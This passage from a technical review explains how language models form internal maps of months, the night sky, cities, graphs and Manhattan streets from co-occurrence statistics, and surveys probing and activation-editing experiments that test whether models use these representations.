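$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl[1+g(t-t_i)\bigr],$$

where $g$ is highest at zero, falls off on both sides and averages to zero over the year. Suppose also that, once the season is given, words appear independently of each other. Averaging over a year of length $T$ then gives

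$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\,\bigl[1+K(t_i-t_j)\bigr],\qquad K(\Delta)=\frac1T\int g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)\,du.$$

If every word's frequency rises and falls by the same proportion in a smooth yearly wave, how often two words appear together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart their peaks are. With a swing of 80% above and below average, two words with the same peak appear together 1.32 times as often as chance predicts, and two words with peaks half a year apart appear together 0.68 times as often. Neither word has to refer to the other for this to happen, because both depend on the season.

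Since the season affects many words at once, its waves have very large eigenvalues. For example, we can add 100 words for each season to the earlier example, such as "ski" and "snow" for winter, and give words of the same season an association of 1, those of neighbouring seasons 0.4 and those of opposite seasons 0.1. The eigenvalue of the yearly waves then grows from 0.9 to 90.9, and that of the alternating wave from 0.3 to 30.3. If we then set the associations among the four season names to zero, we change 16 of more than 163,000 entries. The yearly eigenvalue is still 90.9 to one decimal place, and on the circle the names move only about 1% closer to the centre than the other words. The zeros show up mainly in eigenvalues smaller than 2 in size, which vectors with few dimensions leave out.

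The general argument uses the Davis–Kahan theorem. Roughly, when a matrix changes, an eigenvector can turn by no more than the size of the change divided by the gap between its eigenvalue and the others. In the model, the gaps grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deleted block for the months always has 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the change is negligible next to the gaps, and the leading eigenvectors barely turn.

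Most words in a real vocabulary have little to do with the season and differ mainly in other ways. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) had already shown that yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, also fix the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix. This explains why the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Karkada and colleagues combined this attribute model with the season model. If the season and the attributes affect co-occurrence independently, their eigenvectors occupy separate directions, and the circle remains among them. A similar argument should work for geography, with place replacing season and words such as "fjord" and "llama" replacing "ski", though there are many more possible places than months.

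### Beyond word vectors

All these proofs concern models that learn only from pairs of words. The similar shapes in Gemma's activations are evidence, but not proof, that the mechanism carries over to language models. Karkada and colleagues cite research showing that language models learn simple statistics such as co-occurrence before more complex ones, which makes it plausible that later learning builds on the same layout.

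In *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, Du, He and Su (2026) proved a related result for next-token prediction itself. They considered only a model's last layer, and treated its activations and output weights as freely adjustable numbers. Suppose a project that starts on Monday ends on Tuesday in half of the texts, on Wednesday in 30% and on Thursday in 20%, and that the same proportions hold one, two and three days after every other starting day. In the best solution, the similarity between two weekdays' output weights then depends only on the number of days between them. Three open models, including gpt-oss-20b, have roughly this pattern.

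The symmetry alone does not guarantee a circle, since a table in which all seven days are equally similar has the same symmetry but no circle. The result also requires the symmetry to be exact and the model to have at least as many dimensions as candidate tokens, but a real model has far more tokens than dimensions. Du and colleagues leave both problems open.

Karkada and colleagues say that their theory does not cover the effect of context. When Gemma receives only the word "May", its activation is off the circle in every layer, just as the word vector is. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the activation moves towards its place on the circle from layer to layer.

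The night sky is a more extreme case. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven open models the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects in prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". In six of the models, a linear probe on the eight strongest components of the activations predicted the positions of objects left out of its training data. The best R² for each of these models was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the lowest typical error was between 12 and 21 degrees. The activations reflected the spherical layout of the sky rather than a flat chart. But with general prompts, such as "the temperature of X is", those components contained almost no information about position.

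Part of the reason may be that the probe used the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model output the name of a neighbour of X. Stars that are close together have mostly the same neighbours, and prompts with similar continuations should produce similar activations. In general prompts, the next word has no such link to the star's position.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere, and Storan and colleagues tried to answer. On a sphere, the waves are spherical harmonics. The three slowest place the objects on a globe, and five faster ones should come next. The components appear in roughly this order in five of the seven models. For Mistral Large 2, the average similarity of pairs the same angle apart accounts for 49% of the variation in similarity, much less than the 87% for months in text, so a lot besides distance shapes these activations.

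They then looked for the same layout in text. In the 17-million-word Wikipedia sample, association between the objects had practically no relation to their positions, because most of the names usually refer to something other than the objects in the sky. Association was related to position in four stargazing guides, which total only 131,000 tokens. Vectors from the guides placed 39 objects on the sphere with an average cosine of 0.55 between predicted and true directions, compared with 0.22 when the researchers shuffled the objects. They had picked these four books out of 24 because association in them was correlated with position, so the selection guaranteed some agreement, but only about one book in 24 should pass their test by chance.

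If the guides are representative, a layout can be present in one kind of text but undetectable in the corpus-wide average. A static word vector mixes all uses of a name, whereas a prompt about the night sky may lead a language model to draw mainly on what it learned from astronomy texts. Co-occurrence within that context could then explain the sphere, but the theorems do not describe co-occurrence restricted to one context.

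The sphere is also much less accurate than the models' explicit knowledge of the sky. Of the seven models, gpt-oss-120b was the only one in which the probe found little trace of the sphere. Yet when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it for coordinates directly, it placed more than 70% of the objects within one degree of their true positions. It may have memorized many of these from star catalogues, which list each position separately, so it would not have needed any pattern of co-occurrence to learn them.

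## Experiments in which the map is never written down

When a model is trained on natural text, it is hard to rule out that it copied its coordinates from a gazetteer or a star catalogue. A researcher who writes the corpus can make sure that no text in it gives a position. Several researchers have run such experiments, most of which use real cities identified only by code numbers.

### A million distances and no coordinates

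Park took 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, laid them out on a flat map and gave each a random number. Each line of the corpus gives the distance between two cities in tenths of a degree, such as dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769, and the model processes it character by character. Unlike a name that ends in "-grad", a random number gives no hint of where a city is.

There are seven kinds of line, with a million of each:

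| Kind of line | What it gives | Changes to the whole map that leave every such line true |
|---|---|---|
| distance | distance between two cities | shifting, rotating, mirroring |
| perimeter | length of the outline through several cities | shifting, rotating, mirroring |
| angle | angle formed by three cities, from 0 to 180 degrees | shifting, rotating, mirroring, enlarging |
| triangle area | area between three cities | shifting, rotating, mirroring, and any stretching or slanting that preserves area |
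| compass | direction from one city to another, out of eight | shifting, enlarging |
| inside | whether a city lies within the outline of a group of cities | any shifting, rotating, stretching or slanting |
| crossing | whether the lines that join two pairs of cities cross | any shifting, rotating, stretching or slanting |

The map is a corpus-level structure by the earlier definition. A line about two cities doesn't constrain the positions of the other 5,073, and the prompt "c_4879" constrains no positions. A million distances cover at most 8% of the 12.9 million pairs of cities, but each city appears in about 400 of them, and the whole layout takes only 10,147 numbers to specify. Each kind of line leaves some properties of the map undetermined, as the last column shows. This doesn't affect a linear probe, which can undo stretching and slanting as well as shifts, rotations and reflections.

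Park trained small six-layer language models from scratch, each at first on a single kind of line of text. A linear probe recovered the cities' coordinates from six of the seven models with an R² close to 1. The seventh, trained only on crossings, never did better than chance.

The arrangements looked very different, however, when Park plotted the leading principal components of the activations. Distances gave long threads of cities, angles gave a two-dimensional sheet, compass directions gave separate clumps, and the inside test gave a diffuse cloud. A probe score close to 1 therefore shows that some directions in the activations contain the map, but shows little about the rest of the activations' shape.

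To compare two models, Park computed the dot product of every pair of cities' activations in each, and centred the resulting tables like the table $G$ for the four towns. If the tables are $K$ and $L$, their similarity is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two arrangements differ only by rotation, reflection and scale. (The letters stand for centred kernel alignment.) Models trained on one kind of line scored as low as 0.48 against each other. After training on two kinds each, all the combinations that Park compared scored above 0.84, and the average was about 0.85 even for models with no kind of line in common.

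The shared city numbers can't explain the increase, because the models trained on a single kind of line used them too. Apart from those numbers, a corpus of distances and areas has little in common with a corpus of angles and directions except the city positions from which both are calculated. Park sees this as partial evidence for the hypothesis that neural networks in general converge on similar representations as they learn more tasks, because fewer representations suit all the tasks.

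The most telling result comes from the model trained on all seven kinds of line, whose leading principal components look like a map of the world. Park judged the likeness by eye, but found the components without using any coordinates. This removes a doubt that applied to Llama-2, where the map might have come from the coordinates used to train the probe rather than from the model. The model trained on all seven kinds of line also learned to predict crossings, as did every model trained on crossings together with another kind of line.

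The lines about a city constrain one another only because they all adjust the same weights. When the trained model processes "c_4879", the prompt contains none of the lines about that city, but during training each of them adjusted the weights that turn the digits into a vector. If the vector fits one line but contradicts the others, the model makes errors on those others, and training corrects the vector again.

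A map helps much less in predicting natural text than in predicting Park's corpus. Every answer in Park's corpus is exact and depends only on positions, so a model can hardly predict the answers well without something equivalent to coordinates. Knowing a latitude to a tenth of a degree makes few newspaper sentences easier to predict. Next-token training can evidently produce a map when accurate prediction requires one, but results from Park's corpus don't show how often natural text requires one.

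Park also tested whether the model could add to its map. Park placed 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic, and fine-tuned (further trained) the seven-task model on 100,000 lines that mentioned them, all from one task. The new lines were all consistent with the old map. If the model used a single map for every task, training on one task should have let it use the new cities in all seven. Training on angles achieved this to a considerable extent, but after training on distances the model could use Atlantis only in questions about distance.

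Combining distances with a second kind of line gave worse results than using the better of the two alone. A probe fitted on the old cities also misplaced Atlantis by nearly ten times as much when the new lines included distances as when they did not. A model that had Atlantis in its corpus from the start placed it as accurately as any other region, so its location in the ocean does not explain the error. Whether texts that jointly fix a layout produce it in the model can therefore depend on when in training the model receives them.

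### One corpus, 278 models

Chance also matters. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 models on one corpus of relations between 5,175 numbered cities, varying only the random initial weights and the order of the texts. Their corpus is less pure than Park's because half of its texts print coordinates. But these coordinates belong to invented places that each appear in only one text, so a model can learn from them how coordinates relate to distances without being given the coordinates of any city on the map.

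By the end of training, all the models predicted the corpus about equally well, with losses within 5% of each other. But the maps Yang and Park plotted from the activations differed markedly from run to run. These differences appeared early in training and persisted.

To test whether these differences matter, Yang and Park fine-tuned every model on a task that was new to it. Given four cities, the model had to give the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the other two, including whether the turn was clockwise or anticlockwise. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed the two regions, which should be no harder for a model with one good map of the world.

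On new examples without mixing, the median model was within 10 degrees of the right answer 89% of the time. Most models failed on mixed examples, where accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% and guessing gives 6%. Only 62 of the 278 models exceeded 20.5%, a threshold that Yang and Park set just above the best score of models that had no joint map. Final loss was a poor predictor of which models would succeed. How well a linear probe recovered coordinates was almost useless as a predictor, with a correlation of at most 0.16, which is worrying for anyone who judges a model's map by its R².

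In a separate version of the setup, Yang and Park gave the models each city's true coordinates. They multiplied the two coordinates by a learned matrix and added the result to the city's activation in every layer after the first, during both the original training and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed examples rose from 17% to 90%. It stayed at 17% when they shuffled the coordinates, so that every city had a consistent label but the wrong position. The corpus contained enough information to determine the true positions, but training on it had not given the models a map they could use this well.

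Another experiment separates a model's map from its predictions. Yang and Park took two models that had failed the test and trained them further on ordinary lines from the corpus, while also training their activations to be closer to those of a successful model. They continued to match the activations during fine-tuning, and accuracy on mixed examples rose to 28% and 27%. When they instead trained the two models to imitate the successful model's predictions, accuracy stayed at 7%. Before this training, the two models already agreed with the successful one on the most likely next character 81% of the time, so almost the same predictions can come from very different maps.

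As in Park's experiment, training here combines the texts in the weights, but the result depends on more than the texts. Yang and Park paired the initial weights of each of ten runs with the text orders of the other nine. Initial weights or text orders that had produced a good map did not reliably produce one in a new pairing. The corpus therefore fixes a layout that a model could learn, and one has to test several runs to find out how reliably models learn it.

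Probing studies of large models can rarely compare several training runs on the same corpus. Llama-2 has only one published run at each size, so its scores cannot show how much another run would differ. Much larger models and more varied text may or may not reduce the differences between runs. Yang and Park found differences between runs of Pythia at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but they tested questions about invented people and countries, not maps.

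### An Atlantic of unknown width

Yang and Park then removed every text that related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. Models trained on the remaining texts learned a separate map of each region, and those texts barely constrained how the two maps fit together.

As with the four towns, shifting all the American cities together doesn't change the distances, angles or areas among them and leaves the rest of the world as it was, so the texts would still be true if the Atlantic were twice as wide.

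Rotation is more constrained, because one kind of text gives the Manhattan distance between two cities, which is the sum of the east–west and north–south gaps. Rotating the Americas by 30 degrees would change these sums, but rotating them by 90 degrees would not. Yang and Park note that such texts restrict how the two maps can lie relative to each other, but do not specify exactly how much freedom remains. By the definition, each region's layout can be corpus-level while the layout of the whole world is not.

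None of the 30 models that Yang and Park fine-tuned from this starting point got more than 20% of the mixed examples right. Adding the missing texts after the original training did not help either. The two maps blurred into each other without merging, and the best of 25 further runs reached 19%. But when Yang and Park shifted one model's activations towards those of a model with a joint map, its accuracy rose to 32%. The network could therefore hold a joint map to some extent, but it could not build one from texts added later, much as Park's model could not place Atlantis from distances.

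These models also help interpret Barenholtz's test with whole continents left out, where the Llama-2 probe's R² fell slightly below zero. Yang and Park ran a similar test by fitting a probe on one region and applying it to the other. Models with a joint map scored around 0 or higher, and models with separate maps scored far below 0. When sorting their plots, Yang and Park counted two regions as merged if the score was −3 or higher. The comparison is loose because the models and regions differ, but it suggests that scores slightly below zero are weak evidence that Llama-2's continents are disconnected.

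A natural corpus contains many sentences about flights, wars and trade between continents, so it probably determines the width of the Atlantic. It is less likely to determine the locations of obscure places that texts rarely mention together with anywhere outside their own district.

### City 50337

*Connecting the Dots* had reported a similar experiment earlier, in 2024, with GPT-3.5, which had already learned a great deal of geography. The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned the model on statements of each hidden city's distance and compass direction from 500 known cities. One such statement was that City 50337 is 11,800 km from Santiago.

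A distance from Santiago confines the hidden city to a ring on the globe. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km and rounded the result to the nearest hundred, so the ring is roughly 500 km wide. Two rings usually overlap in two separate areas, and a third ring shows which one contains the city. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model could not pick a close neighbour.

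Ten models trained in this way named the right city 56% of the time on average. Guessing among the five coded cities would average 20%. When asked to choose a typical food of City 50337 from five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, the models gave the right dish a probability of 57%. They estimated distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km, but did worse with cities closer than 2,000 km, a range the training statements never covered.

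Here too, the model combined the distances during fine-tuning, since the questions at the end contained none of them. GPT-3.5 failed when given such distances in its prompt. GPT-4o, a later model, did better with them in its prompt, but not as well as a fine-tuned GPT-4.

However, the model aggregated much less than a map. GPT-3.5 had learned where Santiago and Kinshasa are in its original training, from text that very probably included coordinates. During fine-tuning, it only had to find the place on an existing map that fitted the distances, or perhaps only the famous city that fitted them best. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to other Turkish cities. Random errors of up to 200 km would average out to roughly 10 km over 500 distances, so 500 statements should easily be enough to distinguish the two cities. The researchers attributed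 the mistake to the model's prior preference for well-known cities, and chose the five cities in the main experiment partly for this reason.

Later research supports the idea that fine-tuning often selects something the model already has. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that much of this kind of learning amounts to adding a fixed vector to the activations, which pushes them towards a concept the model already represents. For City 50337, that concept would be Paris.

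Something similar can happen with time. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it began to act as if it were from that century in general. The model presumably already associated the old names with their period, so the training did not have to teach it a timeline.

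Models sometimes fail to combine what they learned from separate texts. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, then put sample replies in its prompt and asked the model its name. It could identify Pangolin, which always answers in German. But it struggled with Albatross, which answers every question with an incorrect "yes" or "no", and with Axolotl, which prefers words that begin with a vowel. GPT-4o was less likely to give the name Axolotl after seeing replies in Axolotl's style than after seeing no replies.

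The statements about City 50337 were also far easier to connect than most natural text. Each used the same code name, and every example included an instruction explaining that the codes stood for real cities. Texts about an actual town are scattered among millions of others and may use several names for it, or use its name for another town.

### Networks learned one link at a time

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues used texts that contain almost no geometry, whereas distances and angles contain a lot. They worked with graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges joining some of them. Each training text contained only two neighbouring nodes. In their main example, many separate paths of equal length lead outwards from a central node.

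After the model trained on the edges alone, its vectors for the first node after the centre and the last node on the same path pointed in similar directions. Vectors for nodes on different paths were less similar. The first and last nodes are several steps apart and never appear in the same text, so the model must have combined the texts about the nodes between them.

The arrangement also seems to help with a difficult task, finding the first node on the path to a given end. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on the edges and on the correct first node for three quarters of the paths. The models then identified the first node on the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes and on paths of up to ten steps. A model that could only look up neighbours would have to trace the path back from the end one node at a time within a single pass. If the vectors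 of all nodes on a path point in a similar direction, the model only has to choose the possible first node whose vector best matches that of the end.

It is surprising that the models arrange the nodes at all, because they could simply have memorized the edges. Let $\Phi(u)$ be the vector of node $u$. A lookup table would score node $v$ as a neighbour of $u$ by

$$\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v),$$

where the vectors can be random and the matrix $W$ records which pairs are joined. In a geometric arrangement, the score is just $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$, so the vectors themselves have to reflect the graph.

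Noroozizadeh and colleagues checked several reasons why training might avoid the lookup table and found evidence against each. Small models could still learn all the edges with their vectors frozen at random values, so they had the capacity for a table. A table was also quicker to learn, forming after two training steps in one small graph, where the geometric arrangement took about a hundred. For sparse graphs such as these, a table doesn't need appreciably more storage than the geometric arrangement.

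To study how the arrangement forms, they turned to a two-layer network that has one vector per node and cannot store an ordinary lookup table. Let $V$ be the table of vectors, with one row per node. A training step changes it to

$$V+\eta CV=(I+\eta C)V,$$

where $\eta$ is a small number and $C$ measures how strongly each pair of nodes should attract or repel each other. Take a chain of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, with one text for each of the three edges. To keep things simple, ignore the repulsion and treat $C$ as constant, so that it links only neighbours. The first step mixes a little of node 3's vector into node 2's. The second mixes the new vector of node 2 into node 1's, which now contains a trace of node 3's. In the algebra, two steps give

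$$(I+\eta C)^2=I+2\eta C+\eta^2C^2,$$

and $C^2$ has an entry for nodes 1 and 3 even though $C$ has none. The texts combine because the edges 1–2 and 2–3 both adjust the vector of node 2.

After many steps, the slow waves across the graph dominate, much as they do in the theory of word vectors. For the chain, the slowest wave that distinguishes the nodes gives nodes 1 to 4 the values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92. These values put all four nodes in order, with node 1 and node 4 at opposite ends and node 1 closer to node 2 than to node 3, even though the three texts describe only neighbours.

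The slow waves dominated even when the vectors had more dimensions (100) than the graphs had nodes. In the network of Prieto and colleagues, by contrast, the circle of months disappeared once every month could have its own direction. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained their network with cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-token prediction, and suspect that it favours slow waves even when there are plenty of dimensions. They have only part of a proof, and they can't explain from a two-layer network why a deeper model would learn this arrangement instead of a lookup table.

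In deeper models the arrangement is messier, perhaps because it competes with a lookup table. Some of these models place neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together, in a zigzag. The zigzag still reflects the graph, but distances in the leading directions no longer match the number of steps.

This experiment bears less directly on natural text than the one with numbered cities. The number of steps between two distant nodes is corpus-level, since several texts are needed to determine it. But a missing edge, like a missing phone book entry, cannot be recovered from the other texts. Texts about real places overlap much more, which might make a geometric arrangement easier to learn. On the other hand, each node in these graphs always has the same one-token name, whereas names in natural text can span several tokens and the same relation can be described in many ways. Noroozizadeh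 and colleagues consider it far from obvious that their findings extend to language. They note that language models have had mixed results when answering two-step questions in a single pass, such as what the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace is.

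## Whether models use the structure they hold

A structure in a model's activations may have no effect on what the model writes. Gurnee and Tegmark warned of this themselves. A probe can recover information that the model's later layers don't use.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, both equal to a person's year of death. If the later layers use $a$ but not $b$, a probe can still recover the year from $b$ with an R² of 1, even though changing $b$ would not change any of the model's answers. Probing cannot show which number the model uses, because the two are always equal.

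To find out, a researcher has to change the activation in the middle of a run, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board. The simplest edit replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h + \alpha u,$$

where $u$ is a direction associated with the property and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. If the answers shift towards later years, and pushes of the same size in random directions have no such effect, then the later layers respond to something along $u$. Researchers can also delete the part of $h$ that lies along $u$, which they call ablation, and see what the model gets wrong. Ablation needs the same comparison with random directions, since almost any damage to an activation can make a model worse.

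### Editing dates

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether Llama-2 uses its representation of time by changing the value of a single neuron. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes one number from the activation and adds back a fixed vector scaled by that number. They looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's, and found one in the 7B model whose value correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They then gave the model prompts ending in "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade, and held the neuron at a series of fixed values. This changed the predicted decade for the song, the film and the book they tried.

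Gurnee and Tegmark also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and ran the model on Wikipedia articles. For one space neuron, the predictions that worsened most were about climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna after a description of Bom Jesus. The loss there rose by 2.1, meaning the right token became about eight times less probable. For the other space neuron, many of the worst cases were the word "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in". For the time neurons, the worst cases were mostly titles of songs and albums. The neurons therefore matter where location or date bears on the next word. But a neuron for the tropics or for Europe could be part of a sorting into regions as easily as part of a map, and they listed only the ten worst cases for each neuron.

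Heinzerling and Inui tested more names and attributes by pushing Llama-2-13B's activations along the directions they had found for each attribute, in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the name. Without an edit, the model correctly answers that Karl Popper was born in 1902. Increasingly strong pushes one way along one of the birth-year directions change the answer to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012, and pushes the other way change it to 1882 and 1880. For 100 people whose names were not used to find the directions, the average rank correlation between the strength of the push and the year in the answer was 0.84.

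The attributes that probes read best did not always respond best to edits. Elevation, which probes read worst, had a rank correlation of 0.88. Longitude was easy to read but reached only 0.55, perhaps partly because its values jump from 180 to −180.

The edits also had large side effects. Pushing along a birth-year direction changed the model's answers about year of death, with a rank correlation of 0.68, which is reasonable because people born later usually die later. But on average, edits aimed at one attribute also shifted the others, with a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the target attribute (0.53 and 0.65 in the 7B model). Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the models partly use a general scale from small to large and convert it into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. The edits to the population of Zittau, a German town, seem to fit this, since the answer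 rose from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, the population of the Earth. So the experiment shows that the model uses these directions, but they may not be purely about time or place.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* edited Llama-2-7B's activations for 1,400 songs, films and books to change their release years. The edits followed a curve through the activations instead of a straight line, with one point for each year from 1950 to 2020. They made the target year more probable, but the effect was partial and depended on the year and the layer. The edits worked best at layers 8 and 14, much less well after layer 15, and not at all from layer 20 onwards, even though probes could recover release dates from the later layers about as well as from the middle ones. Presumably the model has by then copied the date to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer, and no longer uses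 the copy at the title.

The circle of months, which Karkada and colleagues traced to co-occurrence, also affects answers. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, or which month comes four months after January. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for each answer. When they moved an activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order, but when they moved it in a straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours and sometimes went to unrelated words. They worked at layer 28 of 32, so the curve describes the answer the model is about to give and may differ from how the model arranges the names in the question.

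### Editing places

The evidence for places is weaker. Chen, Gan and colleagues (*More than Correlation*, 2023) studied GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave it a city's name followed by "is located in the country of", and changed the activation for the name so that a probe's prediction moved closer to the city's true coordinates. This raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. When they moved the prediction away from the true coordinates instead, accuracy fell by about 50 points, almost to zero.

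Chen and colleagues think better coordinates could add little because the model was already doing about as well as it could. They may be right, but 80 steps in the wrong direction could also simply have damaged the activation, and they reported no random push of the same size for this test.

In a more specific edit, the researchers changed the activation for Tokyo until the probe placed it at Buenos Aires, then passed the result to a classifier they had trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil went up and those for Japan, China and South Korea went down, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. The changes fit a move from East Asia to South America, but they appeared in the added classifier, not in the model's own next-word prediction.

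*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also found mixed evidence for spatial puzzles in which the prompt supplies the layout. Swapping activations in the middle layers shifted the answers, but the study found that the spatial information was fragile and "weakly integrated into decision-making".

In most of these experiments, the prompt's contribution is hard to separate from the corpus's. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) comes closer to separating them, using prompts such as "In 1980, there". Replacing the part of the activation that encodes the year with the same part from another prompt changes the tense the model predicts. Although the prompt states the year, the model can only have learned from the corpus which years are in the past. A model trained on taxi rides can be tested in this way much more thoroughly.

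### Manhattan from taxi rides

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models from scratch on routes through Manhattan. Each text gives a starting intersection and a destination, then lists the turns, such as N, NW and E. No text describes the whole network, which has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, with at most one street leaving an intersection in each direction.

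The street map is a corpus-level structure. A single ride shows only that a series of turns leads from its start to its destination, but rides taken together reveal more of the map. If one ride goes east from A to B, and another goes east and then north from A to C, the street north from B must end at C, although neither ride mentions both B and C. The taxi's current position, by contrast, is a prompt-level state, because anyone with the map can work it out from the starting point and the turns so far.

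Vafa and colleagues trained a model on each of three corpora they made: shortest routes, shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and 91 million random walks. All three models did very well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and a probe recovered the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

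But legal moves can be poor evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random without tracking the board will still make a legal move more than 99% of the time. They therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should allow the same turns from there on. The random-walk model passed this compression test in only half of the cases, and the other two models passed in 10% or fewer.

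They also reconstructed maps from the models' routes, adding a false street only when no real one would fit. Even the random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether a few random mistakes could explain this, they took correct routes and relabelled turns at random, at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

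The models also often failed to complete rides when forced to take detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 75% of the random-walk model's turns with the legal turns it rated least likely, it completed only 51% of its rides. The shortest-route model completed 8% when 10% of its turns were random detours. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

But a driver with a perfect map will also try to take streets that don't exist if she is wrong about where she is. Her mistakes won't look like random relabelling, because they depend on where she thinks she is. We can't tell from the routes alone whether a driver has a bad map or has a good map but is wrong about her location.

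### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the same random-walk model represents the map well but sometimes puts the driver in the wrong place. They averaged the model's activations over many visits to each intersection $v$ and subtracted the overall average, which gives one direction $u_v$ per intersection. To decode the position in a new ride, they chose the intersection whose average was closest to the current activation. At layer 18 of 48, this method was right on at least nine visits in ten for 99.6% of the intersections.

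That result is about tracking a position, which the prompt determines, and it doesn't yet show that the model uses what the probe reads. For this, Beckmann and colleagues took pairs of intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the same destination but require different moves to reach it. They let the taxi arrive at X and then edited the activation once, at layer 11:

$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X.$$

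After the edit, the model chose the move that leads from T to the destination in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections. In the full set of nearly 25,000 cases, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections. The edit changed only the position, so the correct move from T must have come from the model's weights. Yang and Park had done roughly the reverse by giving their models true coordinates, which supplied a map the models lacked.

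Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the model could determine where each street leads. They replaced most of the prompt's activations with averages over many rides, so that no particular route remained, and added the direction for one intersection. They then gave the model a move and measured which intersection's direction grew most at the next token. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

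These percentages probably understate what the model has learned. In a smaller model, the top-five score on this test fell from 59% to 32% over the later part of training, even as the model's driving improved and a linear probe got better at finding where streets lead. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat success on the test as good evidence of a map, but don't treat failure as evidence against one. On the original random-walk model, the linear probe found the right next intersection 89.2% of the time for starting intersections left out of its training.

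The model also uses the direction to its destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a circle in the activations that encodes this bearing, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they changed the encoded bearing, the taxi headed roughly the way they chose. When they removed the circle, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the share of trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23% when the most direct route was 18 to 32 moves long. Removing a random plane instead made no difference. The prompt gives the start and destination but not the bearing between them, so the model must get the bearing from what it has learned about the city's layout.

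A linear formula also predicts latitude and longitude from the intersection directions with an R² of 0.988. Beckmann and colleagues have shown that the model uses bearings, but they don't claim that it uses the coordinates, and it may never do so. An untrained network of the same design gives an R² of about 0.5, so part of the score doesn't depend on training.

### How a good map gives bad routes

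The model represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in activations of 1,600 numbers, and most of the variation among those directions lies in 244 dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition. Normally the signal for the true position is strong enough to stand out. If it weakens while noise grows, another intersection's signal can become the strongest, and the model then favours the moves that are legal there.

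Many of these slips are harmless because the model represents intersections with the same legal moves by similar directions in its activations. It also keeps a record of its recent positions, which usually lets it recover. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the past positions from the activations, their accuracy at decoding the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%.

Vafa and colleagues' tests put the model in situations where it is more likely to make mistakes. On the trips used to draw the map, the most direct route to the destination was typically 32 moves long, compared with 9 in training. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 moves from the destination make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the test rides, but account for 57% of the illegal moves. Detours lead to similar states, because the turn the model rates least likely nearly always points away from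 the destination.

The compression test fails for much the same reason. Beckmann and colleagues could decode the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures arose in the continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

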